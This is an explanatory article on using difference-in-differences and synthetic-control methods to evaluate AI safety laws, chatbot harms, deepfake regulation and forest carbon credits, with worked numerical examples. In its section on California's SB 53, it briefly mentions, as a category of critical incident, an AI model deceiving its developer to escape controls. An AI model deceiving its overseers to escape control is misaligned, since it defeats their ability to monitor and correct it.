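Adjusting for place is easier than adjusting for time. Waymo takes its human benchmarks from studies published in 2024 and 2025, while its own record runs to mid-2026. If human drivers have become safer since the benchmark years, the comparison overstates Waymo's advantage. An independent analysis by Teoh and colleagues addresses this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same areas and years. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that they found Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police.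 This figure is not directly comparable with Waymo's 82% because it includes crashes without injuries.

Human driving gets safer as cars improve. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those of drivers in general, and 90% lower than those of drivers of newer cars with modern safety aids. Waymo had 8% as many claims as the first group and 10% as many as the second, which implies that drivers of newer cars had about a fifth fewer than drivers in general. As newer cars replace older ones, the human baseline will fall regardless of what Waymo does.

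Jang found another difference that neither place nor time accounts for. About half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. In crashes serious enough to involve an injury, a tow or an airbag, someone was hurt in 28% of cases for driverless cars and 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, their share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap with human drivers. Whether to remove that part depends on the question, because having fewer people in cars to injure benefits the public but isn't evidence of better driving.

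The differences between crash types support the view that better driving explains much of Waymo's result. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower than the human benchmark and single-vehicle crashes were 97% lower, but rear-end crashes were only 48% lower. A car has less control over being hit from behind, and Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was usually the one hit. If the benchmark were simply too high, the reductions would probably be more even across crash types.

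These comparisons measure Waymo's whole system against human drivers, so they don't show what any one software update or safety rule contributed. To find that out, Waymo would have to run the old and new software on the same streets in the same weeks.

The comparison is possible because Waymo publishes its mileage, which few other operators do. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent is the number of each kind of risky conversation, by month and model. OpenAI has published one such figure, the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal intent. As of May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.

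## Difference-in-differences studies of laws and rollouts

Laws and new products often reach some places before others. A difference-in-differences study uses the places they haven't reached yet to estimate what would have happened without them. It takes the change in harm where the law or product has arrived and subtracts the change over the same period where it has not.

### From an assumption to an estimate

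The method depends on an assumption called parallel trends. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, state it in terms of averages: without the rule, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount. Then

harm expected without the rule = earlier harm where it applies + change in harm where it does not

Subtracting this from the harm that occurred gives the estimator:

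effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The groups can start at different levels. A state with more chatbot users may have more incidents every year, and the subtraction removes that lasting difference. But if something besides the rule changes in only one group, its effect stays in the estimate. The estimate also requires that the rule had no effect before it started and does not affect harm in the other group.

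Suppose a rule applies in one state but not in its neighbour:

| | Incidents before | Incidents after | Change | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule applies | 100 | 120 | +20 | 20% |
| No rule | 80 | 130 | +50 | 62.5% |

If incidents would have risen by 50 in both states without the rule, the first state would have had 150, so the rule averted 30. A before-after comparison would instead suggest that the rule added 20.

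### Absolute or proportional change

An analyst could instead assume that incidents would have grown by the same percentage in both states without the rule. The first state would then have had 100 × 130 ÷ 80 = 162.5 incidents, and the rule averted 42.5. This estimate is over 40% higher than the previous one, although both use the same four numbers.

The choice between comparing absolute and proportional changes matters most when harm grows exponentially. Suppose incidents double every year in two states and a rule that applies in one of them has no effect. After three years, incidents have risen from 100 to 800 in the state with the rule and from 80 to 640 in the other. Subtracting the absolute changes gives 700 − 560, so the rule appears to have added 140 incidents. If the rule had applied in the other state instead, it would appear to have averted 140. A proportional comparison correctly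 gives an effect of zero in both cases.

The two assumptions are rarely compatible. If incidents start at a in one state and b in the other, and both rise by the same number, d, then they rise by the same percentage only if d ÷ a = d ÷ b. That requires either a = b, so the states started with the same number of incidents, or d = 0, so the number didn't change in either state.

This proof covers two totals. When a study averages over many people, *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) identifies one more possibility, in which some people's outcomes change over time but look the same in both groups, as if a lottery had assigned those people to their groups, while everyone else's outcomes stay stable. Few AI risks are likely to fit that description, because AI use is growing almost everywhere.

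Analysts should choose between an absolute and a proportional scale before they see the results, based on what moves the baseline. New users and cheaper models tend to multiply whatever risk a place already has, so a proportional scale usually suits incident counts better. Several years of earlier data can show which scale the groups moved together on. But Roth and colleagues warn that tests for diverging trends often have little statistical power, so finding no divergence does not establish that the trends were parallel.

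They also describe methods that allow for some divergence. In the example, suppose the gap between the two states had never changed by more than 10 incidents from one year to the next. If it would again have changed by at most 10 without the intervention, the absolute estimate of 30 becomes a range of 20 to 40.

### Studies that show the method at work

Companies create comparison groups when they launch a product in stages. In 2023, the petition site Change.org added an AI tool that drafts petitions. Users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before users in Australia. For *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions and compared those eleven weeks with the 65 weeks before the company began testing the tool.

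The median petition became about 54 words longer, an increase of 49%, and petitions became more alike. Independent raters also judged petitions composed with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points (confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3), so the study found no sign that better text led to more support. The study did not measure safety harms, but a safeguard could fail in the same way, improving a chatbot's answers without changing what people do next.

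ChatGPT was spreading during the same period, and some people would have used it to write petitions anyway. If it spread equally fast in Australia, the subtraction removes its effect. Relying on one comparison country is riskier than using several, because a local event can distort the result. Australia held a national referendum in the second week, which could have changed how people responded to petitions. Corpus and colleagues got consistent results when they added New Zealand and India to the comparison.

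Bans can provide a similar test, although people may evade them. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, using public records of 88,022 users of the code-sharing site GitHub over sixteen weeks. During the ban, Italian developers' output of code and new projects fell by 6.4% relative to the comparison group. It fell by 15.2% among the quarter who had joined GitHub most recently and did not change significantly among the rest.

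*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied the same ban and found nearly the opposite for beginners. It compared Italy with Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after. Less experienced Italian users became about 10% more likely to record any output on the first two working days of the ban. An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that releases of finished software fell by about half on those two days among users who listed an employer or other organisation.

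These studies differ in their comparison countries, time windows and measures of output. The time windows alone probably don't explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues found an 8.7% fall among all users in the first week. The number of contributions can also fall while the share of people who contribute rises. A regulator who had seen only one study could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about beginners.

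Workarounds weakened the ban. Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. In general,

measured effect = effect on people the ban really blocks × share of people it really blocks

If a fifth of Italian developers kept using ChatGPT despite the ban, a measured fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of 8% among the others. The 8% is the effect of a ban that nobody can evade, so the effect of this ban was 6.4%. An evaluation of a safety rule that some people evade should also credit it with the smaller effect.

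The extent of the leak is uncertain. The larger fall in the first week fits the idea that more people found workarounds later, but the estimated falls for the four weeks were 7.9%, 2.9%, 0.7% and 7.4%, so the effect did not shrink steadily. Researchers also disagree about which alternatives Italians could use. Bonabi and colleagues report that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were not yet available in Europe, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use both.

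### Studies closer to harm

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, come closer to measuring harm. They identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika", a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, and compared these users' posts in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who did not discuss AI assistants. They matched users on their earlier activity and the words they used. Signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts increased more in the Replika users' language than in the comparison groups'.

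This is worrying, but it is weak evidence that Replika caused the distress. People choose when to start using a companion, and Yuan and colleagues note that grief is a common motive. Someone whose partner has just died would probably have written more about loneliness over the next year even without Replika. Matching on earlier posts cannot correct for an event that happens just as the person starts. The study also measured language, which software classified with about 90% accuracy in tests, rather than diagnoses or acts of self-harm.

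The nearest example for state AI laws concerns elections. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) uses detection software to estimate how much of each campaign's material came from AI, based on websites, emails and social media posts from 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. By then, 26 states had passed laws that banned deceptive AI content in elections or required campaigns to label it.

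Gueorguieva and colleagues' first analysis only partly adjusted for lasting differences between states. It found that candidates in states with a ban used 14.8% more AI content than candidates in states without a law, possibly because states where campaigns used more AI were more likely to pass laws. The difference-in-differences analysis, which compared each state with its own earlier elections and with other states in the same year, found no overall association between the laws and AI use. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI content once a law applied, but candidates for state and city office did not. The researchers caution that even the federal result does not show that the laws changed behaviour.

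The outcome is broader than what the laws cover. Most of the laws apply only to "materially deceptive" content, usually only in the 30 to 120 days before an election. The researchers measured all detectable AI content, including harmless text on a candidate's website. A law could have eliminated every deceptive video without noticeably changing that total.

As of early December 2026, no comparable study of a state chatbot law or frontier-AI law appears to have been published.

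### How a law can distort its own evaluation

Companies may respond before a law takes effect. If early compliance had cut incidents in the first state from 100 to 90, the earlier calculation would give (120 − 90) − 50 = −20, missing a third of the 30 incidents averted. The "before" period should therefore end before companies had reason to expect the law. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), for example, outcomes began to diverge before the US TAKE IT DOWN Act passed.

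Displacement has the opposite effect when harm moves into the comparison group. Suppose the rule removes 30 incidents from the first state, but 10 of them reappear in the second. The second state then has 140 incidents instead of 130, and the estimate becomes 20 − 60 = −40. The true reduction across both states is 20, so the estimate is twice as large as it should be. Comparing the treated state with distant states as well as neighbours can help if harm moves across nearby borders. It helps less with online harm, which can move anywhere.

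A company may also change its product everywhere. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how Character.AI, a site where users chat with AI characters, stopped offering open-ended conversations to under-18s from 25 November 2025. If one state's law prompted such a change, minors in every other state would benefit too, and a comparison between states would show no effect, however many children the law protected. National laws also leave no untreated state, so an evaluator would need to look for comparisons in other countries or among exempt companies.

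A law that requires reporting can appear to increase harm even when it reduces it. Suppose a state has 100 harmful events and people report 40 of them. A new law cuts harmful events to 80 but doubles the share reported to 80%, which produces 64 reports. Reports rise by 60% while harm falls by 20%. Subtracting the change in reports in a state without the law doesn't correct this, because the share reported there didn't change. A better outcome measure is one recorded the same way before and after the law, such as hospital visits or answers to a fixed set of test conversations.

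Efforts to detect harm may have a similar effect. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake risk rose by 1.77 standard deviations around Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, even after they adjusted for media attention. They suggest that attackers learned from the challenge. More people looking for deepfakes could also have raised the count.

### Laws that start at different times

States seldom pass similar laws on the same day. Researchers call this staggered adoption, and for decades they usually analysed it with a two-way fixed-effects regression:

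harm = state's usual level + year's usual level + effect × law in force + error

The variable "law in force" is 1 once a state's law has started and 0 before. The regression works if each law has one constant effect. If effects change over time, its estimate can be badly wrong, because it uses states that already have a law as comparisons for states that adopt one later.

In the example below, harm would have stayed at 100 everywhere without any laws.

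| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, law from year 2 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| State B, law from year 3 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| State C, no law | 100 | 100 | 100 |

State A's law averts 10 incidents in year 2, its first year, and 30 in year 3, perhaps because companies take time to comply. State B's law takes effect in year 3 and averts 10 incidents that year. Comparing B with A between years 2 and 3 gives −10 − (−20) = +10. B's law appears to have added 10 incidents only because A's law averted 20 more incidents in year 3 than in year 2.

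A regression on states A and B averages this false +10 with the correct −10 from A's first year, so it estimates no effect. With state C included, it estimates that the laws avert 10 incidents a year. The true average over the three state-years with a law is 16.7 incidents averted.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna published a remedy in 2021. They estimate a separate effect for each group of states that start together, in each later year:

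effect = (harm in that year − harm in the last year before the law) − (change over the same years in states still without a law)

Using state C as the comparison gives estimated effects of −10 and −30 for state A and −10 for state B, which average to the correct −16.7. Without state C, evaluators could not estimate any effect for year 3, because every state would have a law by then. They therefore need some states to remain without a law.

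The old regression may be less dangerous in practice than the example suggests. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching to the Callaway and Sant'Anna type of estimator reversed the sign of the result in 14.9% of comparisons, but the sign reversed and the two estimates differed significantly in only 3.9%. The newer method's standard errors were 40% larger on average, so it needs about twice as much data for the same precision.

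There is still particular reason to use the newer method for AI laws, because their effects probably change as companies learn to comply and release new models. Gueorguieva and colleagues used the older regression, so the election results may have this bias. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) has a similar weakness. It compares programmers who start using AI with colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months, but some of those colleagues may already have been using AI and still getting faster.

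### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. Comparing California with other states would reveal little about the law's effect, because developers generally release the same model across the country. Comparing companies by location also fails because, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California's AI laws apply to any company with users in the state, even if its headquarters are elsewhere.

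Incident reports are no better as an outcome measure. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" that SB 53 covers. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and should be so rare that a count of zero would not show that the law had worked. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Companies that monitor their models more closely will find more of these. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" covers only harm that has occurred, so European reports cannot serve as a comparison.

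A more realistic study would measure companies' practices, such as how long each company takes to publish a safety report after releasing a model and how many of the risks named in its framework the report covers. Smaller developers that are exempt from SB 53's main duties could form the comparison group, though they would be an imperfect match because they have fewer staff and often less capable models. Because the law is already in effect, researchers would have to collect the earlier figures from archived documents, ideally from before the bill was introduced in 2025. The study could show whether the law made companies more open, but it would not measure whether people were safer as a result.

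New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days in most cases. New York has adopted California's definition of an incident, so the act's additional effect may be mainly faster reporting.

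No good comparison group exists for that effect. The two laws cover many of the same companies, and a company that has prepared a report for New York within three days can send it to California too. The best remaining option is an interrupted time series of reporting delays. Starting before January, developers would need to log when staff first notice a problem, when they judge it serious and when they report it. The logs should include near misses, because reportable incidents will be too rare to show a trend.

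Illinois offers a better opportunity. The state's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. The state could draw lots to decide which companies have their first audit early that year and which have it at the end, with those still waiting as the comparison group. If an outside team tests every company in the same way in 2027, the outcome could be the share of serious weaknesses that each company fixes within 90 days.

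Standard methods for calculating confidence intervals need many treated and untreated groups, as Roth and colleagues explain, and there would be very few companies. A lottery allows a simpler calculation. With six companies, there are 20 ways to choose the three that go first, so the probability that those three would all improve more than the other three by luck is 1 in 20. Any weaker result would be unconvincing. Companies expecting an audit might also fix problems early, so the 2027 test should come before they know their place in the order.

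### The state chatbot laws

State chatbot laws are more promising because there are many of them. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counts nearly 100 bills introduced in more than 30 states this year. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws. States without one can serve as a comparison group until they pass their own.

Evaluators should not average the effects of laws that require different things, because the average would not represent the effect of any one law. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes two such laws. In California, companion chatbots must periodically remind users that the chatbot is not human, and companies must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Utah's law applies only to mental health chatbots and includes rules on privacy and advertising.

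Researchers should first check whether chatbots behave differently from state to state. Testers could open accounts in every state and hold the same scripted conversations each month, starting before any new law takes effect. Researchers can compare states if reminders appear only in California. If reminders appear everywhere, researchers should instead compare companies that changed their products at different times.

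A law's effect on hospital visits for self-harm could be too small to detect. If chatbots contribute to 1% of visits and a law halves that contribution, total visits would fall by 0.5%, which ordinary variation between years could easily hide. The share of self-harm conversations in which a chatbot responds badly is a more sensitive measure, and it already adjusts for growth in use. Companies would have to supply it by state, month and age group for at least a year before the law starts, using the same definition of a bad response throughout.

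Ten of this year's new laws have specific provisions for minors, so a study can also compare minors with adults. Suppose bad responses per 1,000 conversations rise by 5 among minors and 20 among adults in states with such a law, and by 15 and 18 in other states. The increase is 15 smaller for minors than for adults in the first group and 3 smaller in the second, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 12 per 1,000 conversations. Researchers call this a triple difference. *Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (2023) extends the Callaway and Sant'Anna approach to triple differences.

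Using adults as a comparison group accounts for anything that affects all users in one state, such as a local news campaign. But the method underestimates the effect if companies also make the product safer for adults. Poor age checks also cause underestimates, because minors who claim to be adults are counted as adults.

Virginia could set up such a study from the start. Its legislature sent two chatbot bills to JCOTS for study instead of passing them, so the state belongs in the comparison group for now. JCOTS recommends that any future law include a review of its impact after enactment. By then it will be too late to collect the "before" figures, unless companies have kept them or testers have already begun their monthly conversations.

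## Synthetic controls for a single law or platform

When only one state passes a law, or only one website closes, researchers may not find an existing comparison group that had been following the same trend. The synthetic control method builds one by taking a weighted average of untreated units that matches the treated unit's past as closely as possible. The same weighted average then estimates what would have happened to the treated unit without the law or closure. Abadie and Gardeazabal developed the method in 2003 as an extension of difference-in-differences for cases where parallel trends are hard to defend, according to *Splash! Robustifying Donor Pools for Policy Studies* (2023).

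### Building the mix

The analyst starts with a donor pool, units that the law does not affect but that face similar pressures. *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (2026) cautions that a larger pool is not always better. With many donors and a short history, some mix of donors will fit the past by luck and then predict poorly afterward.

Each donor then gets a weight. Let H(t) be harm in the treated unit in month t, Dⱼ(t) harm in donor j, and wⱼ that donor's weight. The analyst chooses the weights that minimise

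Σ [H(t) − Σⱼ wⱼDⱼ(t)]², summed over the months before the law,

subject to wⱼ ≥ 0 for every donor, and w₁ + w₂ + … + w_J = 1.

After the law starts, the weights stay fixed and the gap is the estimated effect:

effect in month t = H(t) − Σⱼ wⱼDⱼ(t)

In this invented example, one state passes a law after month 3 and three others do not:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4, after the law | Weight |
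|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 50 | 56 | 62 | 60 | |
| Donor A | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 | 0.75 |
| Donor B | 80 | 92 | 104 | 120 | 0.25 |
| Donor C | 90 | 70 | 95 | 60 | 0 |
| Synthetic control | 50 | 56 | 62 | 69 | |

A mix of three parts A to one part B reproduces the first three months exactly. The same mix gives 69 incidents in month 4, so the law averted 9. A difference-in-differences study that weighted the three donors equally would find almost no effect (+0.3), because C's erratic numbers would distort the comparison.

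The limits on the weights keep the counterfactual between the lowest and highest donor, so the method never extrapolates. They also tend to leave most donors with no weight, so readers can see exactly which places stand in for the treated one. But no mix of donors can match a unit with more harm than all of them. *Heterogeneous Synthetic Learner for Panel Data* (2022) describes variants for such cases. One allows a constant gap between the treated unit and the mix, and another estimates the remaining misfit and corrects for it.

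### Placebo tests

With a single treated unit, the usual formulas for confidence intervals do not apply. Researchers instead pretend that each donor in turn passed the law, build a synthetic control for it from the other units, and see how large a gap appears where there was no law. For every unit they calculate

ratio = average squared gap after the law ÷ average squared gap before it

Dividing by the earlier gap keeps a poorly fitted donor from appearing to show a large effect. The p-value is the treated unit's rank, counting from the largest ratio, divided by the number of units. With J donors and one treated unit, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(J+1). This is also the probability that the treated unit would rank first by chance if the law had no effect and every unit was equally likely to have the largest ratio. A study with 9 donors cannot get a p-value below 0.10, and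 reaching 0.05 takes at least 19.

*Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) reviews 31 applications and finds that small pools of comparison units are common. The assumption that every unit was equally likely to be treated is also doubtful, because legislatures do not pass laws at random. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) treats its placebo ranking as a "transparent diagnostic" rather than a test with a guaranteed error rate.

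### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and MrDeepfakes

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, which Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University released in February 2026, is the fullest use of synthetic controls on an AI harm so far. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a US federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025, after the president had indicated support. On 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, shut down after a service provider withdrew.

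Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one intervention and looked for its effect on three other sites. Website A is a forum with a section for fakes and deepfakes. Website B is an image-sharing site whose users tag their posts "AI-generated", "Fakes" or "Celebrities". The researchers withheld both names to avoid sending the sites visitors. On the third site, 4chan, they studied a board for adult requests. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86.1% were requests for fake explicit images of someone, usually a private individual such as a classmate, colleague or girlfriend.

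The data covered 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, of which 23 came after the House vote. The donors were other sections of the same site, such as those for amateur photographs or cartoons. Posting in those sections should depend just as much on the site's overall popularity but should not respond to a law on deepfakes. The researchers dropped donors with sparse data and excluded donors from the placebo ranking if their own synthetic controls fitted them badly.

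| Section | Weekly outcome | Average gap after 28 April | Ratio | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 79.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 25.8 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 68.0 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 15.4 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
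| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 6.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 27.1 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 43.4 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The gaps equal roughly half of average weekly posts in the section on Website A, a third on 4chan and a tenth in Website B's AI-generated category. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved deepfake activity between platforms rather than suppressing it.

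Two of the table's rows need particular care. The study counts the 4chan result as significant because it has the smallest p-value possible with nine donors, but a result that extreme would still occur by chance one time in ten. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, so it was recovering from an outage just as the "after" period began. On Website B, the "Fakes" tag showed no significant change, even though it covers images altered to look like someone else, which is close to what the Act bans. The "AI-generated" tag did change significantly, but it can also cover pictures of people who do not exist.

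### Did the two events cause the rise?

A law against deepfakes should discourage posting everywhere, while the closure of a large site should send its users to the remaining sites. The study can estimate only the combined effect of the two. If the closure had added 1,037 posts a week to Website A and the Act had deterred 300, the gap would still be about 737 even though the Act had worked.

Activity on MrDeepfakes could plausibly have moved to other sites. The site itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum. In 2018, two large sites for sex advertising closed soon after Congress passed laws against them, and advertising on offshore sites grew within months.

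But MrDeepfakes seems too small to account for the whole increase. It had collected 48,734 posts in about seven years, or about 130 a week, while Websites A and B together gained 840 extra posts a week. Website A also gained an estimated 2,560 newly active contributors over 23 weeks, but only 1,880 people had ever posted on MrDeepfakes. Some of the newcomers may have only looked at images on MrDeepfakes, and MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average in its last months. Even so, most of the extra posts probably came from somewhere else. Nobody measured how much activity stopped when MrDeepfakes closed, so the net change across all sites can't be calculated from the study.

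The timing does not point clearly to late April either. On Website A, posts began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March. On Website B, AI-generated posts dipped slightly until mid-June and then climbed sharply. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users of different sites reacted at different stages. That is possible, but the three starting points could also have separate causes.

The early rise may reflect enforcement of the UK's Online Safety Act, which required websites to complete an assessment of illegal content by 16 March 2025. The researchers refitted Website A's synthetic controls as if the intervention had begun on that date. The average gaps hardly changed, at 762.7 posts and 102.7 contributors, but the ratios rose about eightfold, to 634.9 and 201.7, because the "before" period no longer included the weeks when the section was already diverging from its synthetic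 controls. The choice of start date therefore doesn't explain the rise. But users anticipating the American law, users reacting to the British one and an unrelated boom would all produce the same pattern.

The most serious doubt is whether AI-generated content would have outgrown other genres anyway. The donors are all other kinds of pornography. Better or cheaper image generators make deepfakes easier to produce but not amateur photographs, so the donors cannot be used to estimate how much deepfakes would have grown from better tools alone.

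This could mislead if, for example, a section had 1,000 posts in week 1 and gained 10 every week while every donor stayed flat. The best flat fit to the first 25 weeks would be 1,120 posts, but the section would average 1,360 over the next 23 weeks. The method would therefore attribute 240 extra posts a week to a law that had no effect. The ratio would be about 12 for any constant weekly increase, and about 27 if posts instead grew by 3% every week.

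Real donors are not flat, so these figures are only a rough benchmark. Steady growth could produce ratios as large as those for contributors on Websites A and B (25.8 and 15.4). The ratios for posts (79.1 and 68.0) are well above what steady growth could produce, so posting probably sped up. Displaced users could have caused that, but so could a new generator or a popular guide to using one, since tools tend to improve in jumps.

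The intervention may also have affected the donors. Some people who left MrDeepfakes probably posted in ordinary sections too, which would raise the synthetic control and hide part of the increase. If existing members switched from ordinary sections to deepfakes, the synthetic control would fall and the increase would look too large. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* describes how to keep such donors and subtract the estimated effect on them, but the method still needs some donors that the intervention certainly did not affect.

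A stronger study would add AI-generated images of invented people to the donor pool. These benefit from better tools as much as deepfakes do, but the Act does not ban them. Website B uses the same tag for deepfakes and images of invented people, so its images would have to be relabelled first.

The three sites are also poorly suited to measuring deterrence. Website A does not appear to honour removal requests, and posts on 4chan often disappear before anyone could process a request. The data end in September 2025, but platforms had until May 2026 to start removing images on request. The study therefore cannot show whether the removal duties work, though it is good evidence that the vote and the closure did not cause deepfake posting to collapse on these sites within five months.

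### Paying for a counterfactual in advance

Forest conservation is one field where money can depend on the baseline. REDD+ projects protect tropical forest and sell credits, each for a tonne of carbon dioxide that would otherwise have entered the atmosphere. First-generation projects calculated their credits by forecasting deforestation without the project and subtracting the deforestation they later observed, so a higher forecast gave them more credits to sell.

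West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, compared these forecasts with synthetic controls for 27 projects in six countries. They built the controls from areas outside the projects that had faced similar pressure from nearby deforestation. After they discarded poor matches, 26 project sites remained, and only six of those showed some evidence of having reduced deforestation.

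For the 18 projects with enough public data, the forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020. The synthetic controls supported 5.5 million of them, or 6.2%. The final version, which *Science* published later that year, put the share at 6.1%. In Peru, where projects did best, they saved an average of 686 hectares a year. Under the projects' own baselines, 3,661 hectares a year would have been lost.

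West and colleagues give three likely reasons for the inflated baselines: developers extrapolated from alarming past trends, the rules typically fixed a baseline for ten years regardless of later changes, and some developers may have exaggerated on purpose. An earlier study of Brazil shows the danger of a fixed baseline. Government policy cut deforestation sharply after 2004, but projects there had based their forecasts on the high rates of earlier years, so they could claim credit for reductions that the policy caused. An AI company that projected last year's rate of harmful answers forward could likewise claim credit for a decline it didn't cause.

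### The dispute over the forest results

In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) called for the *Science* paper to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them work for the company Space Intelligence, and one advises the certification programme of Verra, which had certified the projects. Their objections are specific enough to judge separately from these interests.

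They began with the satellite data, which miss some deforestation and report some that did not happen. If both error rates are the same in the project and its donors, then

measured difference = true difference × (detection rate − false alarm rate)

One study of drier parts of Africa found a detection rate of 19% and a false alarm rate of 8%. A project there that saved 100 hectares would appear to have saved 11. In wet tropical forest, the rates were 83% and 0.2%, so the same project would appear to have saved about 83. The same calculation applies to AI safeguards that evaluators judge with imperfect software. Suppose a classifier catches 60% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If total use stays the same, a safeguard that prevents 100 harmful conversations will appear to have prevented 55.

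Some donors were also poor matches. For one project in the rainforest of the Democratic Republic of Congo, three of the four donors were in savanna woodland and the fourth was over 600 kilometres away. Logging concessions covered the whole project area and none of the donors, even though the project's purpose was to stop a concession from becoming active.

The original study had checked its synthetic controls by fitting them to the first part of the pre-project years and testing them on the rest. It accepted a final gap of up to 0.5% of the project's area. Mitchard and colleagues point out that some projects had lost less forest than that in total, so an error of more than 100% could pass. They proposed two stricter tests:

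- The largest gap in the test years must be less than 20% of the project's total deforestation by the end of those years.
- The typical error in the test years must be less than five times the error in the fitting years.

Only 6 of 30 sites passed both. The critics also removed one step that had narrowed the choice of donors, and the conclusion reversed for seven sites. The estimate for one Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its synthetic control to 2,500 hectares more.

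Finally, they found two errors in the conversion from hectares to credits. The study had used the wrong baseline figures, and it had compared its results with the 89 million credits that projects had forecast instead of the roughly 65 million they had issued. Correcting both errors would raise the share of genuine credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. The main conclusion would still hold, since more than 90% of the credits would lack support. The complaints about donors and satellite data are more damaging because redoing the arithmetic can't resolve them.

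The certifier Verra objected in *A non dogmatic critique of West et al 2023* that the study treated synthetic controls as the correct baselines without considering that they might be the ones that were wrong. Two years later, West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025) accepted part of this argument in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation*. They acknowledge that after-the-fact estimates can be sensitive to the choice of method and that no single method is definitive, but maintain that they are still more reliable than the projects' forecasts.

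### Checking with other methods

The best response to a disputed synthetic control is to check whether other study designs give similar results. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026), which West co-authored, combined six evaluations of 44 projects. Some of the evaluations used synthetic controls and others matched individual plots of forest. One of the six, *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), applied synthetic controls to 52 projects in 12 countries. The science magazine Eos reported that this study could verify only 13.2% of credits.

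The combined results are more favorable to the projects than the 2023 study was. Of the 44 projects, 36 appear to have reduced deforestation, though only 12 of the reductions were statistically significant. But in total, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations support (confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). The average project had overclaimed by a factor of 4.1. The overall ratio is higher because a few projects that issued very large numbers of credits were among those that overclaimed the most.

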